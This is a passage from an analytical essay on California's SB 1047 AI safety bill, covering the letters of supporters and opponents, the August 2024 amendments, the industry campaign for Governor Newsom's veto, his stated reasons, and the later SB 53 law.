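Bengio and his colleagues wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both legislative chambers on 7 August, the same day as Lofgren's letter. They called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation" of AI. They considered it a light measure because it required no licence or government permission to train a model, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them strictly liable for a catastrophe. They believed some catastrophic risks might emerge within years rather than decades.

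They were answering the bill's opponents in general, especially AI investors, rather than Meta or Google. On innovation, they said only the largest startups could afford to train a covered model, the bill was less restrictive than the rules in Europe and China, and basic safety checks would increase public confidence in AI. They compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which industry and governments had deliberately worked to make safer.

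Companies would have to pay for tests, audits and lawyers whether or not the risks were real, so the signatories were wrong to argue that if the risks were "science fiction", companies should not mind being held accountable for them. Their stronger argument was that these costs were small compared with the harm that the bill might prevent. They had considerable authority on how AI systems might become dangerous but less on how companies would respond to a state law, and they gave no more figures on the latter than Meta or Google did.

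Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned as a governance researcher at OpenAI earlier in 2024, also supported the bill and predicted that it would not stifle progress. The veto meant nobody could test his prediction or the companies' opposite one.

Kokotajlo particularly valued the protections for whistleblowers. He told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that OpenAI's safety process required. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful, because if no model that existed in June 2024 was large enough to be covered, a model from 2022 was not either. The July text did protect employees who reported smaller models, but only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

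The whistleblower protections mattered more for future models. Because developers would have written their own protocols and chosen the tests, their employees would often have been the first to know if the testing was poor. California law mainly protected workers who reported illegal conduct, so it did little for those who reported a dangerous practice that broke no law. The bill would have let employees take their concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner.

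Meta and Google mostly did not address these provisions in their letters. When The Markup asked about them, Google declined to comment and Meta declined to make its head of California policy available. Lofgren wrote that she supported the provisions, though she opposed the bill as a whole.

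## The letters' part in the amendments and the veto

Wiener had a chance to respond to Meta in the 3 July draft, about a week after Sherman probably wrote, but that draft kept developers' main duties. The larger changes came on 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill. By then legislators had also heard from Google, Microsoft, Mozilla, Representative Lofgren and Anthropic, so timing alone cannot show whose letter mattered. The committee was also the last to consider the bill before the full Assembly voted, which made it a natural place for concessions regardless of who had written most recently.

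### The August changes

Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists nineteen changes. Four of them correspond to well-known objections:

| Change | Did it answer Meta or Google? | Who else had objected | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care replaced reasonable assurance | Partly: Meta had said that testing standards did not exist | Mozilla and its co-signatories | No agreed tests |
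| No Frontier Model Division | Not in the quoted passages | Anthropic | An existing agency took over its main tasks |
| No penalty of perjury | Not in the quoted passages | Y Combinator and startup founders | Developers still had to file statements of compliance |
| A permanent $10 million threshold for fine-tuning | Partly: Meta had objected to obligations on open models | Open-source developers | The original developer still had duties covering cheaper modifications |

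Reasonable care means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Courts already apply that standard in negligence cases, and the amended bill listed factors for them to weigh, such as the quality of the developer's safety protocol. The change made the legal test more familiar but did not supply the benchmarks Sherman said were missing. The amendments also gave developers some more time, because they now had to record their specific tests before releasing a model instead of before training it.

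The $10 million threshold protected people who fine-tuned someone else's model, but it helped Meta less because the original developer still had to consider the modified copies. No agency could change the figure, so Meta also lost the chance of a lower limit, which would have ended its responsibility sooner.

A clarification about causation came closer to addressing Meta's complaint. A developer would be liable only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled". In Calvin's example, a criminal turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could have built the dangerous model from scratch just as easily. The original developer would not be responsible, because its model had made no difference.

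Google stood to gain from the removal of the rule requiring cloud providers to publish uniform prices. Calvin attributes the removal to feedback from "startups and larger companies" without naming any. Google may have asked for it, but no quoted passage of its letter mentions prices.

Some amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them only to the Division. The attorney general could also have sought penalties against auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

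### Whose objections Wiener answered

Anthropic's influence is the best documented. On 23 July its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Dempsey proposed holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, rather than enforcing the rules before any harm occurred. The Markup adds that Anthropic wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division.

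Wicks's committee adopted much of this three weeks later. It removed the Division from the bill and allowed civil penalties only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes Wiener as saying he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". Anthropic was probably not the only reason for every change, since Wiener had also told a Y Combinator audience in July that he was open to dropping the Division.

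The perjury amendment addressed a claim in a Y Combinator letter, signed by more than 130 startup founders, that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The Markup traces the claim to the perjury provision, which applied to developers who lied to the state about a model's design or testing. Being wrong about a risk was not perjury, but removing the provision also removed the basis for the claim.

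Meta appears to have been less interested in amendments. Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, met the Los Angeles Times editorial board the week before the committee's decision. He repeated Meta's worry about innovation, especially in open models, and called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". Meta declined to discuss the amendments once they were public.

Wiener thanked critics for their feedback in his statement on the day of Meta's letter, but he also warned that some in the technology sector opposed "any and all forms of AI regulation", the Washington Examiner reports.

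One news report, *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, describes the amendments as concessions meant to appease critics "like OpenAI, Meta and Google", and says that some reflected Anthropic's suggestions. This is good evidence that Google and Meta's opposition put pressure on Wiener. But the report does not trace any amendment to either company's letter, and trade associations that spoke for both companies had been making similar objections since March.

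The amendments mostly failed to win over the industry. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, a coalition that included TechNet told Assembly members that the amendments touched on certain concerns, such as perjury, but failed to address most of the "core concerns". The coalition still objected to developers' liability for modified models, the shutdown requirement and the checks on cloud customers. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI also remained opposed. He thought the changes might appease "a couple of leading AI companies" but did little for universities and open-source developers.

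### The campaign for a veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day. Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, gives the votes as 48 to 16 and 30 to 9. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 in the Assembly on the evening of the vote. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave 49 to 15 for the Assembly in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29 to 9 for the Senate in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. California legislators can add or change votes after a roll call if the result stays the same, which probably explains the differences.

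Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, so opposition had grown even though the text had become milder. The Assembly majority was six votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so the decision rested with Newsom.

Lobbyists were already concentrating on Governor Newsom, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an "intense lobbying campaign" by the technology industry. Neither description mentions Google or Meta approaching Newsom.

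Both companies were also connected to the campaign for a veto through groups they belonged to. TechNet, which had both as members, signed the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), a letter to Newsom dated 6 September. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched, also favoured a veto. These groups made much the same case to the governor that Meta and Google had made to legislators, though membership does not show that either company wrote or paid for a group's appeal.

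Members of Congress gave the opposition support from Newsom's own party, which the companies could not provide. On 15 August eight California House Democrats, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, urged him to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and the Chamber's coalition quoted her in both of its appeals.

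Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again four days later to the Assembly Speaker, Robert Rivas, with a copy to Newsom. They acknowledged "great improvements" in the amended bill and welcomed the public reporting requirements, but they still thought it would push developers towards closed models. They argued that a dangerous open model released in another state would reach California over the internet anyway. The argument held only for developers that did no business in California, since the bill covered those that did, wherever they were based.

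Their case also differed from Meta's because they feared that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies could shape the regulations to protect their own power.

*Setting the Record Straight*, by Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, replied to Pelosi and the eight signatories of the first letter. Gandhi accused them of repeating industry "talking points" and told them to pass a federal law if they disliked a state one, since Congress could override California. He also cited a poll in which 77 percent of likely California voters supported the bill. The Center for AI Safety had commissioned a poll with that result, and its question described the safeguards without mentioning any costs. A Chamber of Commerce poll found only 28 percent in favour, but its question warned of fines on small startups, so neither poll is a reliable guide to what voters thought.

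Gandhi's accusation rests on the similarity of the arguments. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that the science committee's staff, whose advice they relied on, routinely consulted industry. But the staff also consulted academics and government agencies, and many academics opposed the bill for their own reasons. The companies may have influenced the representatives, but the two sides' letters don't establish that they did.

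Some of the companies' own staff disagreed with their employers. The September statement that called safety testing feasible was a letter to Newsom supporting the bill, from at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. They were a small fraction of those companies' current and former staff, but some knew how safety testing was done. LAist listed Anthropic as a supporter of the bill, but the company was more cautious than that suggests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain.

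### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection was that it chose which models to regulate based on their cost and the computing used to train them. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it would impose strict standards on even basic functions "so long as a large system deploys it".

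The argument about size appears in the Chamber's veto request, sent three weeks earlier, but not in the quoted passages of Meta's or Google's letter. The request called the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow" because cheaper models could cause critical harms "unchecked". The two passages are similar enough that Newsom or his staff may have taken the point from the Chamber, but they could also have found it elsewhere, since it is an obvious criticism of any size threshold.

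The argument that small models can be as dangerous as large ones is also an odd reason for giving Meta and Google what they wanted. A legislature might respond to it by extending the rules to small models, whereas the two companies wanted lighter duties on large ones. Newsom's point about settings is weak because a general-purpose model that could help someone build a weapon would be dangerous even if its developer had released it for writing emails. Rules for hospitals or power stations would not reach the person misusing it.

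Other parts of the veto message are closer to the letters. Newsom's worry about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public resembles Meta's warning that the bill would deter innovation and Google's warning about California's standing. He wanted regulation to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was still developing. That fits Sherman's complaint that the science was unfinished, although Lofgren and the Chamber had made the same point to Newsom more recently.

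On other questions Newsom sided with Wiener. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He therefore rejected the claim in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the harms the bill addressed were "entirely theoretical". He also wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. This directly rejected the view that AI safety should be left to Washington, and it leaves little room for Meta's objection about fragmentation. He did not mention open models, Meta's main concern, or name any company.

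Newsom had also expressed doubts before Meta sent its letter. At a symposium in May, he warned legislators that California could put itself "in a perilous position" if it regulated too much or chased "a shiny object". The Chamber quoted this warning to him in September. His reasons may therefore resemble the industry's partly because lobbyists were adapting their case to views he had already expressed.

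Google and Meta may still have influenced Governor Newsom in ways that would not appear in a veto message. But the case for their influence is an inference from shared arguments and associations, and his published reasons match the Chamber's letter better than either company's.

### What replaced the bill

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group to advise on regulating the most advanced models. Its three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their final report, published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill but recommended more openness from developers and a system for reporting incidents. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group also found that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks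 had grown since its March draft.

Wiener used the recommendations for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects certain employees who report serious risks.

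Most of the duties that Meta, Google and their allies had fought over are missing:

- SB 53 does not require developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and Wiener's office says it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.
- It does not prohibit the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.
- Developers need not be able to shut a model down, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes in comparing the two bills.
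- Cloud companies do not have to investigate customers who buy large amounts of computing.

The same committee added outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 "over tech opposition", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The audits would not have begun until 2030, and the legislature had removed them by September. In its September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee explains this and other cuts, including a reduction in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, as responses to "opposition concerns".

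The new law avoids the problem Sherman raised, a lack of standards, by requiring less of developers. A company must describe its tests and do what it has promised, but the state does not specify how good the tests must be. Meta can publish the weights of a very large model without having to show that every modified copy will be reasonably safe.

SB 53 still selects models by size. It applies to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom therefore signed a law with the feature he had criticised most in 2024. SB 53's lighter duties may have made a rough threshold more acceptable to him. The threshold may also have mattered less to his veto than his message implied.

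Anthropic supported SB 53. The committee's September summary lists the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents, and CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet as opposed unless the bill was amended. It includes a note that some groups may not have updated their positions after the latest changes. It does not list Google or Meta as a supporter or an opponent.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. Even a full record of the law's first year would be little help in judging the letters' predictions. Meta expected companies to hold back open models because of responsibilities that SB 53 does not impose, and Google's warning about California concerned a bill with much heavier duties and penalties.
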